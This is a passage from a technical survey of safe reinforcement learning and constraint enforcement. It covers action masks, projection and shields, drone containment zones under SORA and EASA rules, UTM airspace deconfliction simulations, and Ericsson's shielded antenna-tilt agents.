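| Method | Average reward, most likely plan | Violations, most likely plan | Violations, drawn plans | Worst scenario in any run, drawn plans |
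|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.686 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 99.5% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| Certified set | 0.574 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 0% | – | – |

An average violation rate can be misleading. One CPO policy's most likely plans broke a limit in 3.4% of missions, which is within the budget, but all the violations were in one scenario, where the rate was 17%. The certified-set policies kept violations within 5% in every scenario and earned about as much as the Lagrangian ones. During training, they broke a limit in about 4% of missions, compared with 7% to 18% for the methods that trained to an average budget and made progress.

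These results rest on three training runs per method, and the Lagrangian and CPO policies were still improving when training stopped, so training on more missions might have reduced their violations. The 2024 state-wise method hardly learned anything here, but it is meant for tasks with many steps, and each of these missions involved a single decision.

All the constrained methods lost reward mainly by standing down too often. In the two hardest scenarios, unconstrained training found a safe and effective plan in three of six attempts, so such plans existed. Together, the five constrained methods that learned found such a plan in only three of 30 attempts.

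### Enforcing a limit at every step

Action masks, introduced in the section on motion, also work with policies that choose at random. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three routes, and the first route crosses a no-fly zone. The mask sets that route's probability to zero and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

Masks work well for limits that a computer can check in advance. The unconstrained policies of Bagci and colleagues, which had no mask, entered closed airspace in 1,000 of 3,000 tests because the reward did not penalize this. Their policies with a mask on the strike routes never entered it. But a mask on routes does not prevent other violations. Lagrangian policies with the mask broke limits by losing aircraft in 203 of 3,000 tests, compared with 12 violations for those without it. The difference came from two poor training runs, so it is weak evidence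 that the mask did harm.

Projection, the standard safety filter from the first section, suits continuous actions such as speeds. When the limits are linear, finding the closest safe action is a quadratic programme:

minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to Ga ≤ h

Each row of G and h is one linear limit on the action. A barrier function can supply such a limit. Suppose a drone close to a fence on its east side may fly east at no more than 4 m/s. If the policy proposes 7 m/s east and 3 m/s north, projection returns 4 m/s east and 3 m/s north.

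A constraint layer builds the correction into the network as its last step. One recent design, HardNet, takes the network's output f and limits of the form l ≤ Af ≤ u, and returns

f + A⁺[max(0, l − Af) − max(0, Af − u)]

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalised inverse that exists even when A is not square. For the drone, Af is the eastward speed, so an output of 7 becomes 7 − (7 − 4) = 4. The result always satisfies the limits if the rows of A are independent. This condition restricts the possible shapes. A policy that outputs two speeds can have at most two independent rows, so the layer can enforce a rectangle of permitted velocities but not an octagon.

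A shield derived from a model blocks any action that could lead out of the recoverable set, which a computer finds in advance by pruning. For example, a drone might be 60 m from the fence and approaching it at 16 m/s. If it accelerated for a second, it would be 42 m away at 20 m/s and would need 50 m to stop, so the shield replaces that action. If it held its speed instead, it would be 44 m away and would need only 32 m to stop, so the shield allows that action. Ericsson's shield for mobile-network antennas, covered in a later section, applies the same idea to a system that does not move.

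| Method | What the designer must know | Cost while running | What survives an error in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | which of a finite list of actions to forbid in each state | one check per action | the policy never takes a masked action, but may take an unsafe one that the rule missed |
| Projection | a convex set of safe actions in each state | one quadratic programme per action | safety, if the error stays within the bounds used to build the set |
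| Constraint layer | linear limits on the output in each state | a short matrix calculation | the output meets the written limits however badly the network is trained, even if the limits are wrong |
| Shield from a model | how each action can change the state | a quick look-up, after a calculation that may be very large | safety, if the model includes everything that can actually happen |

None of these methods can correct a limit that is wrong. Bagci and colleagues stress that this applies to their own system, which uses HardNet to give every uncertified plan a probability of zero. The system never chooses an uncertified plan, but a learned risk model determines which plans are certified, so some certified plans still break a limit.

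### How enforcement changes learning

Projection can make learning harder because it maps many proposals to the same action. Near the fence, proposed eastward speeds of 5, 7 and 10 m/s all become 4 m/s and earn the same reward. If the best speed is 2 m/s, a policy that proposes 7 m/s gets no indication that it should slow down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

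How much it matters depends on where the designer puts the filter. Some training methods calculate gradients through the filter, as if it were part of the policy. The derivatives of the executed speeds (east, then north) with respect to the proposed ones are then

[0 0; 0 1]

The zero in the first row means that changing the proposed eastward speed has no effect, so the policy learns only about its northward speed. If the policy controls only one quantity, such as the torque on a pendulum, the whole gradient is zero.

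The designer can instead treat the filter as part of the environment. A second network, the critic, then learns the filter's effects from experience. Because it learns them only approximately, its estimates may still help improve the policy. Markgraf and colleagues proved that both arrangements have the same optimal value under mild assumptions, so they differ in how easily training finds a good policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections that arrangement could match or beat the alternative.

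The usual correction is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 7 m/s then scores worse than one of 5 m/s, which pushes the policy toward the safe range. This penalty is less risky than the ones in the first section because the filter still enforces the limit, so a badly chosen weight can slow learning but cannot let the drone cross the fence.

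A policy can also learn to depend on its filter. Markgraf and colleagues describe training with the filter in the environment as learning an unsafe policy for a safeguarded environment. A drone policy might keep proposing 7 m/s toward the fence because the filter always reduces it to a safe speed. The policy would look safe in every test, but the drone would hit the fence if the filter failed or an engineer removed it. The penalty reduces this dependence but doesn't rule it out, so operators should also record how often the filter intervenes.

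Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem. The policy may have learned to rely on actions that the filter now blocks, without learning a safe alternative. Oh and colleagues' result from the first section, that an ideal filter does not reduce performance, applies to a policy trained with that filter.

### Safeguards on three control tasks

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) measured these effects on three simulated tasks. Two were balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadrotor. In the third, the policy ran a household's battery and heat pump, and had to keep the room temperature and the battery's charge within limits.

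They compared projection with a ray mask, which pulls every action toward the centre of the safe set. If the drone could fly at up to 10 m/s in either direction but only speeds up to 4 m/s were safe, a linear ray mask would multiply every speed by 0.4. Proposals of 5, 7 and 10 m/s would become 2, 2.8 and 4 m/s. Because these speeds are still different, the policy could learn which is best. But the mask also changes safe actions, turning 3 m/s into 1.2 m/s.

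The researchers ran each combination ten times with three training methods. SHAC calculates gradients through the simulator, while PPO and SAC estimate them from samples. The table shows average returns, excluding runs that got stuck. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Training method | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
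| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Household energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Household energy | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| Household energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |

Safeguards helped PPO greatly on the two balancing tasks, where staying safe is closely tied to earning reward. They made SHAC worse on the quadrotor. In the energy task, the ray mask gave SAC its best result and PPO its worst, possibly because the best actions there often lie on the edge of the safe set. Engineers could not have predicted much of this from the safeguard alone, so each combination of safeguard, algorithm and task needs its own test.

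The effect of the lost gradient was visible in the pendulum task, where two of the ten SHAC runs with projection got stuck, compared with one without a safeguard and none with the ray mask. Adding the distance penalty brought projection roughly level with unsafeguarded SHAC training, although some pendulum runs still got stuck. When Walter and colleagues ignored the ray mask in calculating gradients, the gap on the quadrotor closed, but one or two runs got stuck in every task.

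Safeguards also made training much slower. On the pendulum, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection as it did without a safeguard, and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. The researchers used general-purpose solvers and expect custom ones to be faster.

The shape of the safe set can also reduce performance. Walter and colleagues represented safe sets with symmetric shapes called zonotopes to keep the calculations quick. A symmetric set near an obstacle has to shrink on both sides, so a drone close to a fence could lose room to move away from it as well as toward it.

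## Delivery drones: ground buffers and reserved airspace

The earlier sections took the fence around a drone's flight area as given, but the operator has to decide where to put it. Before the first flight, the operator must also show an aviation authority that the drone will stay inside the fence or, if it leaves, come down where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The operator then has to keep its drones clear of those flown by other operators.

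### Three zones around a flight

An international group of aviation authorities wrote the method that European regulators now use for drone flights above the lowest level of risk. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) defines three zones:

- The flight geography is where the drone flies in normal operation. It can be a corridor along each route or a larger area that allows for many routes.
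- The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. If the drone enters it, something has gone wrong, and the drone or its crew must carry out a contingency procedure, such as stopping and flying back.
- The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the area beneath the contingency volume. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the crew starts an emergency procedure, such as cutting the motors, so that it comes down within this strip.

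The planner may use only the flight geography. The outer zones leave room for the fallbacks when the drone fails to follow its plan.

SORA calls the first two zones together the "operational volume". Traffic managers use the same term for a block of airspace that one drone reserves for a stated time, and that is what it means in the rest of this section.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since adopted the method. Its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones are no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft. If one crash in 100 over a district would kill someone, a drone flying there may go out of control at most once in 10,000 hours to meet the target. Over a more crowded district, it would have to be more reliable.

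SORA expresses this as six levels of assurance. The level depends on the drone's size and top speed, the number of people below, the air traffic nearby and any measures that reduce the risk. At the lowest three levels, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At the highest two, the drone needs a type certificate from EASA, as an airliner does.

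The population figure covers the land under all three zones. Widening the buffer can therefore move the operation up a level, even when no drone needs to fly in the added strip, because that strip may include a housing estate.

Some risk remains beyond the buffer, since a drone that stops responding to its controls could keep flying. SORA also covers an adjacent area, which extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed. According to CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation*, this distance has a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s covers 3.6 km in three minutes, so the 5 km minimum applies. The more people live in the adjacent area, the stronger the evidence the operator needs that the drone cannot fly beyond the buffer.

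### Calculating the zones for one drone

Consider a delivery drone with four rotors that measures 1.5 m across, flies at up to 20 m/s and keeps below 100 m in normal operation. EASA's example formula for the width of the contingency volume is

S = S_sat + S_hold + S_map + V t + V²/(2g tan Θ)

The first three terms allow for errors in satellite navigation (3 m by default), in holding position (3 m) and in the map (1 m). V is the drone's top speed and t is the reaction time, which is 1 second if a person has to respond. The last term is the stopping distance from the section on motion, with a braking deceleration of g tan Θ. Here g is 9.81 m/s² and Θ is the angle to which the drone tilts in order to brake. At 45°, the width is

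3 + 3 + 1 + 20 + 20.4 = 47.4 m

The contingency volume also extends upward. EASA adds 1 m for the error of a barometric altimeter, 0.7Vt for a climb during the reaction time, and V²/(2g) for the height the drone would gain if it turned all its speed into altitude. The top of the volume is then at

H = 100 + 1 + 14 + 20.4 = 135.4 m

For the ground risk buffer, the operator of a multi-rotor drone can calculate how far the drone would travel if its motors stopped at that height:

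V√(2H/g) + half the drone's width = 105.1 + 0.75 = 105.8 m

A simpler rule makes the buffer as wide as the volume is high, plus half the drone's width, which gives 136.1 m.

The table compares this drone with a slower one and with one whose automatic geofence reacts in 0.2 seconds. EASA allows shorter reaction times for automatic systems, but the 0.2-second figure is invented. The last row shows how much width is left for normal flight if the operator controls a strip of land 400 m wide.

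| | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s, automatic reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the contingency volume | 22.1 m | 47.4 m | 31.4 m |
| Top of the contingency volume | 113.1 m | 135.4 m | 124.2 m |
| Ground risk buffer, from the fall | 48.8 m | 105.8 m | 101.4 m |
| Width left for normal flight | 258 m | 94 m | 134 m |

Doubling the speed costs the operator almost two-thirds of its usable width. The faster reaction recovers about a quarter of that loss.

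The defaults do not suit every drone. The drone in the section on motion can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop, not the 20.4 m given by the default braking figure. Using the default would make its contingency volume about 30 m too narrow. EASA offers its formulas as examples, and operators may use more detailed flight models if they explain and document them.

The way a drone comes down can affect the size of its ground buffer more than its speed does. EASA gives the example of a fixed-wing drone that flies at 30 m/s and glides 20 m for every metre it descends. If the emergency system only switches off the motor, the drone needs a buffer 2,990 m wide. If the system also sets the control surfaces so that the drone cannot glide, 151 m is enough.

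A parachute can widen the buffer a drone needs. Suppose the drone in the calculation above has a parachute that opens in 1 second and lowers it at 5 m/s. In a wind of 8 m/s, the drone would drift far enough to need a buffer 237 m wide, more than twice the width for a free fall. The operator may still prefer the parachute, because SORA gives credit for a softer impact.

These widths depend on the drone's top speed, so they keep the drone away from the edge even when it is flying slowly, as the fence moved inward does in the section on motion. But because the zones are fixed, an inspector can check them on a map.

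### Reserving airspace before departure

SORA covers collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, but leaves collisions between two drones to a future edition. EASA expects an operator with many drones to keep them apart from one another. For drones that belong to different operators, the aviation industry has developed a system called unmanned traffic management, which works as follows:

1. The operator divides a planned route into a chain of operational volumes, each with a fixed location, an entry time and an exit time.
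2. A service supplier compares this chain with those that other operators have filed.
3. If two volumes overlap in both space and time, the operator of the later request delays its departure or changes its route.
4. After take-off, the drone's position reports show whether it is inside the volume that is active at that moment.

Conformance is the share of flight time that a drone spends inside its reserved volumes. The main technical standard, ASTM F3548, includes a service that monitors each operator's conformance over many flights. An operator with persistently low conformance may be drawing its volumes badly or misjudging how well its drones hold their course.

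*A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's requirement that operators construct the volumes so that the drone is inside an active one for at least 95% of its total flight time. Where regulators forbid overlaps between flights of equal priority, the supplier must also check that a new chain of volumes has no such overlaps before accepting it.

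The no-overlap rule is a hard limit on the plan, but the 95% rule lets a drone spend up to 5% of its flight outside its volumes, or one minute of a 20-minute delivery. Like the average budgets in the previous section, the 95% rule limits how long the drone spends outside, but not how far it strays or whether another drone is there.

ASTM plans to relax the no-overlap rule where regulations permit overlaps, according to its *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, which also lists priority, negotiation and fairness between operators.

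### NASA's simulations of block length and wind

Reserving a crossing for longer gives a drone more time to pass through, which should be safer, but it also keeps other drones out for longer. If each drone reserves the crossing for 30 seconds, up to 120 can pass in an hour. At 120 seconds each, the maximum falls to 30.

Pradeep, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off at NASA in *Simulation Studies of 4D Volume-based Pre-departure Strategic Deconfliction under Wind Uncertainty*. They simulated package deliveries from two depots in the San Francisco area, with 500 flights per depot in every scenario. The drones cruised at 20 m/s, so a block with a 30-second transit time was 600 m long. A scheduler adjusted departure times so that no two drones from different depots would reach a crossing too close together.

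The scheduler assumed still air. The researchers then added a wind of up to 15% of the drones' airspeed, or 3 m/s. They switched off the simulator's in-flight collision avoidance in order to test the schedule on its own. They ran two sets of scenarios:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings in the route network | 2 or 16 | 16 |
| Average time between requests on each route | 120 s | 75 s |
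| Transit time of each block | 30, 60 or 120 s | 30, 45 or 60 s |
| Width of each block | 200 m | 100 m |
| Minimum time between departures on a route | 120 s | same as the block's transit time |
| Wind directions | north, south, east, west | east, west |
| Speed control | constant airspeed | constant airspeed, or ground speed within 5% of 20 m/s |

The researchers defined a near-collision as two drones from different depots coming within 50 feet (15 m) of each other both horizontally and vertically. They assumed that one in ten near-collisions would be an actual collision.

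In the first set, longer blocks and more crossings in the network each reduced the number of drones that a depot could send out per hour. But longer blocks did not always reduce near-collisions. In some cases, the estimated risk was around one collision per 1,000 flights. SORA's target for collisions with crewed aircraft in uncontrolled airspace is one per 10 million flight hours. Society may accept a higher rate when nobody is on board either aircraft, but probably not one that is thousands of times higher.

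In the second set, drones that kept a constant airspeed had more near-collisions when the blocks were shorter. But drones with shorter blocks could also leave at shorter intervals, which made the traffic denser, so this result does not show that short blocks are dangerous in themselves. The first set is a better test of block length alone because it kept the traffic on each route about the same for every length.

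Controlling ground speed made a much clearer difference. When the drones kept their ground speed within 5% of 20 m/s, no run had any near-collisions, and the drones spent less than 0.5% of their flight time outside their volumes.

### Why wind defeats the schedule

A drone that holds a constant airspeed moves slower over the ground in a headwind and faster in a tailwind, so it can follow its route exactly and still reach a crossing at the wrong time.

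In an invented example, drone A has to fly 6.8 km to a crossing and drone B has to fly 4 km to the same one, both at 20 m/s. The scheduler sends A across first and B a minute later. A then meets a 3 m/s headwind, which is a crosswind for B.

| | Departure | Planned time at the crossing | Actual time at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 12:00:00 | 12:05:40 | 12:06:40 |
| Drone B | 12:03:20 | 12:06:40 | 12:06:42 |

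The wind has cut the gap from a minute to about two seconds. With a planned gap of two minutes, these two drones would have been safe. But the delay grows with distance, so a drone that had flown twice as far would arrive two minutes late and use up the longer gap too. Changing the schedule can also bring together two drones that would otherwise have missed each other. This is probably why longer blocks did not help consistently.

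If drone A kept its ground speed at or above 19 m/s, it would be at most 18 seconds late. To keep its ground speed at exactly 20 m/s, it would need an airspeed of 23 m/s. It therefore needs some spare speed, and the planner has to include the energy for it in the battery budget.

The absence of near-collisions in these runs does not establish the very low rates that aviation authorities usually demand. The researchers ran each combination of settings only once. Even if the 1,000 flights in a run were independent, a run with no near-collisions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per 1,000. The other runs with no near-collisions make such a high rate less likely. The simulation also assumed that the drones could hold their ground speed, which strong gusts might prevent.

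Pradeep and colleagues conclude that reserving blocks before departure is not enough for drones that fly at a constant airspeed. They recommend adding in-flight services, such as warnings when a drone leaves its volume, or changes of speed and route to keep drones apart. A scheduler that used a wind forecast could presumably also remove much of the error in advance, but the study did not test one.

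### The Airbus and Johns Hopkins simulations

In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov and colleagues from Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found a much larger and more consistent benefit from reserving airspace. They simulated two kinds of traffic. In one, drones flew out and back between random points in a 25 km by 25 km square. The other covered a 5 km by 5 km square in Denver, where half the flights were warehouse deliveries and the rest included inspections of roads and railways.

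When every operator took part and the drones met the 95% conformance requirement, scheduling prevented about 99% of collisions in both cases. This percentage hardly changed between 100 and 600 flights an hour, but the number of collisions still rose with traffic. If it rises with the square of the number of flights, as it would for drones that cross paths at random, ten times the traffic would cancel out the 99% reduction. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest capping the number of flights at whatever level meets the safety target.

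When only 75% of flights took part, the number of collisions prevented fell by 25% in the simple case and by 41% in Denver.

| Share of flights taking part | Collisions remaining, simple case | Collisions remaining, Denver |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1% | about 1% |
| 75% | about 26% | about 42% |

The Denver figure is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. The schedule protects a pair of drones only if both take part. With 75% participation, both take part in 56% of pairs, which leaves 44% unprotected. A drone that obeys every limit can still collide with one whose operator files no plan.

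Raising conformance from 95% to 99% made little difference in the simple case, the only one in which Evans and colleagues tested it. This seems to contradict Pradeep and colleagues' conclusion that conformance above 99% greatly improves safety, probably because the two teams modelled different errors. Evans and colleagues gave each drone random errors in speed, heading and altitude, but left out the weather and assumed that a drone could keep to its planned schedule as well as its route. In the NASA simulations, a steady wind made drones increasingly late along the whole route.

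Operations with the same conformance figure can therefore carry quite different risks. A drone that often strays a few metres outside its volume but soon returns may rarely meet another, while one that stays on its route but runs a minute late may reach a crossing just when another drone has reserved it. The NASA runs with high conformance also used a different form of speed control, so their success probably came from controlling arrival times, not from the high percentage itself.

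The estimates also assume that scheduling does not change the share of close encounters that end in collisions. Collisions were rare in the simulations with scheduling, so Evans and colleagues counted how often drones came within 42.5 m of each other and multiplied by 0.176, the share of such encounters that were collisions without scheduling. They also left out restricted airspace, which could force many routes through the same gap and raise the risk there.

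### Buffers between reserved volumes

Two operational volumes can touch without breaking the no-overlap rule. Each drone may spend up to 5% of its time outside its volume, so drones in adjacent volumes can collide even if their plans do not overlap.

Xue and colleagues estimated this risk for pairs of volumes that are both active for one minute. They assumed each drone's position follows a normal distribution, with a 95% probability that the drone is inside its volume. They counted a collision when the drones came within a cylinder with a radius and height of 10 feet (3 m). The table gives the estimated collisions per billion flight hours, if the two drones fly for a total of one hour.

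| Arrangement of the volumes | Buffer tested | Without the buffer | With the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an angle, medium size | 500 ft (152 m) | 53 | 12.5 |
| At an angle, larger | 500 ft | 73 | 17 |
| At an angle, smaller | 500 ft | 187 | 7.5 |
| Parallel and side by side | 100 ft (30 m) | 3,500 | 0.95 |

The layout of the volumes matters more than the size of the buffer. A 100-foot buffer between parallel volumes reduced the risk by a factor of about 3,700, while a 500-foot buffer between volumes at an angle reduced it by a factor of only 4 to 25. Smaller volumes were riskier than larger ones when they touched, because the drones flew closer together, but safer when there was a buffer, because a drone that fits in a small volume is less likely to stray far from it.

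Xue and colleagues propose replacing the no-overlap rule with a requirement to keep volumes far enough apart to meet a stated safety target. Operators would also have to show that their drones' positions follow the assumed distribution, because the 95% figure doesn't describe the other 5%. A steady headwind would also be a problem for this model because it makes drones consistently late instead of scattering them around the planned position. Larger buffers also leave room for fewer flights. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only light traffic.

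The same four researchers and a NASA colleague later made the size of the buffer adjustable. de Alvear Cárdenas, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Buffer for Strategic Deconfliction with Probabilistic Operational Intent*, used ellipses instead of rectangular blocks. The operator files an ellipse that should contain the drone 95% of the time, and the scheduler enlarges it to whatever level of confidence the regulator wants. If the errors follow a bell curve in two dimensions, the ellipse grows as follows:

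| Confidence | Size of the ellipse, in standard deviations | Increase over the 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.45 | – |
| 99.9% | 3.72 | 52% |
| 99.9999% | 5.26 | 115% |

In tests on four simulated delivery networks in San Francisco, the buffers grew most at confidence levels above 99.9%, which, as with the battery margins, depend on the far tails of the bell curve. Ellipses estimated the time needed between drones at a crossing more accurately than blocks did, so the drones could fly closer together. Networks with more crossings still had longer delays and a higher collision risk with either shape.

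All these buffers depend on the drone being roughly where it should be. A drone with a failed motor or a lost navigation signal may be far from its reserved volume. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) calculates how common such flights can become before scheduling alone fails to meet the safety target. The threshold falls as traffic gets denser. With twice as many drones in the air, a stray one is about twice as likely to hit something, so the share of stray flights has to be about half as large. Above the threshold, operators also need a service that warns them when a nearby drone has left its volume, and possibly other ways to keep drones apart in flight.

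### The proposed US rule

By 2024, drone flights beyond the pilot's sight had begun in many countries, but only on a small scale, according to Xue et al. (2024). Under current US rules, Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver for such flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed separate rules, Part 108, to make these flights routine.

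The proposal would keep all flights at or below 400 feet (122 m) above the ground, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Drones would have to take off from designated, access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries. The FAA would therefore set or approve some of the envelope's outer limits, and the operator would plan within them.

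Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. Exceptions would cover aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

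The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the law gives it 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. It sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) notes in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the contents were not yet public. The rule was still under review on 3 December, so the final requirements may differ from the proposed ones.

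## Network coverage: changing antennas without dropping users

An agent that retunes a mobile network has to predict whether each change will push coverage below the required minimum, and a wrong prediction can cut off customers.

### What tilting an antenna changes

A base station's antenna concentrates its power in a beam that is typically a few degrees high, and operators can tilt the beam remotely. The trade-off from the first section, between users near the mast and those at the edge of the cell, arises because a beam that points further down passes below the people at the edge. (A cell is the area that one antenna serves.)

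Received signal power is the strength of the signal that reaches a phone. Engineers measure it in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 10 means a tenth of the power. Interference is the power that arrives on the same frequency from other cells. A phone's data rate depends on the ratio

SINR = power from its own cell / (power from all other cells + noise)

Coverage is the share of users, or of the area, with an adequate signal. Capacity is the number of users a cell can serve at once at a given data rate. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) explains that tilting an antenna down slightly covers a larger area with less capacity, while tilting it down further adds capacity but can leave holes in the coverage.

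Each cell's performance also depends on the antenna tilts of neighbouring cells. With 21 cells and 16 possible tilts for each, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations, so a planner cannot try them all.

### A coverage floor as a hard limit

Let θ be the list of tilt angles, T(θ) the average throughput (data rate) per user, and N(θ) the number of users with an adequate signal. The planning problem is then:

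maximise T(θ) subject to
N(θ) ≥ N_min
θ_min ≤ θ_c ≤ θ_max for every cell c
|θ_c − current tilt of c| ≤ Δ for every cell c

The first limit is the coverage floor. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same objective and a similar floor for an agent that learns by cautious experiment, which the next section covers. The planner can check the other two limits exactly. The cap Δ on each change reduces the harm from a bad prediction, because the operator can measure the result of a small step and reverse it.

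In an invented example, two identical masts face each other and always use the same tilt. Each serves 80 people near the mast, who are 8° below the horizontal as seen from the antenna, and 20 at the edge of the cell, who are 2° below it. The beam is 10° high. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, give a common approximation for its shape, in which a user's signal weakens by

12 × ((user's angle − tilt) / beam height)² decibels

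With the beam pointed straight at them, nearby users receive −85 dBm and edge users −106 dBm. A phone needs at least −110 dBm. Each user has 0.2 MHz of bandwidth and gets 0.2 × log₂(1 + SINR) Mbit/s, or nothing if the signal is too weak. (From the other mast, nearby users receive at most −114 dBm, at an angle of 1°, and edge users −109 dBm, at 2°. Noise is −120 dBm.)

| Tilt | Signal at the edge | Users with an adequate signal, per mast | Average throughput |
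|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | −106.5 dBm | 100 | 1.49 Mbit/s |
| 6° | −107.9 dBm | 100 | 1.64 Mbit/s |
| 7° | −109.0 dBm | 100 | 1.70 Mbit/s |
| 8° | −110.3 dBm | 80 | 1.70 Mbit/s |
| 10° | −113.7 dBm | 80 | 1.75 Mbit/s |

If the planner can choose any whole number of degrees, the best tilt without a floor is 10°, which leaves a fifth of the users without service. With a floor of 95 users per mast, the best tilt is 7°, and the average throughput is only 3% lower than at 10°. Losing the edge users hardly affects the average because their connections are slow even at 7°, where they receive about 3% of the total throughput.

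Which tilts are allowed also depends on the definition of an adequate signal. At 10°, the edge users' SINR is still 1.3 dB, because interference from the other mast has weakened along with their own signal. A floor that required only an SINR above 0 dB would therefore allow the 10° tilt.

### Ericsson's shield

The best-known attempts to make tilt-setting agents safe came from the network equipment maker Ericsson. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) simulated 7 base stations with 21 cells and 2,000 users. At each step, a learning agent could leave a cell's tilt unchanged or raise or lower it by one degree, within a range of 1° to 16°.

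The agent's reward was

−log(1 + COV² + CAP² + QUAL²)

where the three terms measure the risk of poor coverage, too little capacity and excessive interference. Coverage is only a soft limit here. If COV rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while QUAL falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward improves even though coverage is worse.

The shield added protection as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tilt change for a cell.
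2. One or more trusted baselines propose their own. One baseline was a set of rules already in use for tilting antennas, and another was a model trained on past tilt changes.
3. A neural network predicts the cell's coverage, capacity and interference after each proposed change.
4. The shield carries out the change with the best prediction.

Without the shield, the agent began with much worse coverage than the rules provided and improved as it learned. With the shield, its coverage was close to that of the rules from the start and soon became slightly better on average. When the shield had two baselines of different quality, it picked the better proposals.

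Aumayr and colleagues also tried a shield that made no predictions. At first it followed a baseline almost all the time, then it let the agent make more of the decisions as the rewards improved. The shield avoided most of the early damage but did not check individual actions.

These results cover only part of the trade-off, because tilt had no effect on capacity in any of the experiments. Most of the tests also used a predictor trained on data from the same simulator, which probably made accurate predictions easier. A predictor trained on data from a real network performed about as well, but it was also tested only in simulation.

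### Safety relative to a baseline

Aumayr and colleagues define safety as doing at least as well as a baseline whose performance the operator already accepts. The predictor then only has to rank the proposals correctly, so an error that affects all of them equally does not change the ranking.

But the definition does not guarantee a minimum level of coverage. Suppose an operator wants at least 1,900 of its 2,000 users to have a signal. If a mast fails and the baseline would cover 1,820, an agent that covers 1,840 counts as safe despite missing that minimum. An agent that covers 1,940 on a normal day, when the baseline covers 1,980, counts as unsafe even if it greatly improves throughput. The method also needs a good baseline, a limitation Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge.

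Vannella and colleagues instead train their agent on records of a baseline's past decisions. The agent copies the baseline wherever the records contain too few similar cases. The designer sets the minimum number of cases, from zero, which removes this protection, to a number so high that the agent always copies the baseline.

### Limits written in temporal logic

A year later, another Ericsson team criticised baseline-relative safety because it ties safety to the reward and cannot block specific unwanted behaviour. In *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021), an engineer instead states limits in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The formula □ covHigh sets a coverage floor by requiring high coverage at every step. The weaker □◇ covHigh requires only that coverage always recovers eventually, so it allows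 outages.

Their system sorts simulated experience into a finite set of states, such as high or low coverage, and estimates how likely each tilt change is to lead from one state to another. It then searches for sequences of states that break the formula. The shield blocks an action if it has at least a 10% chance of leading to such a sequence.

With a formula covering SINR, coverage and interference, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76% to 81.6% and the total reward by 68.5%. In another comparison, it cut the number of unsafe states from 994 to 639. Almost a fifth of the states in the first test still broke the rule, which is not surprising with a 10% threshold. If each of 20 actions carried an independent 9% risk, the shield would allow all of them, yet the chance of at least one violation would be 85%. Nikou and colleagues note that the threshold can be stricter.

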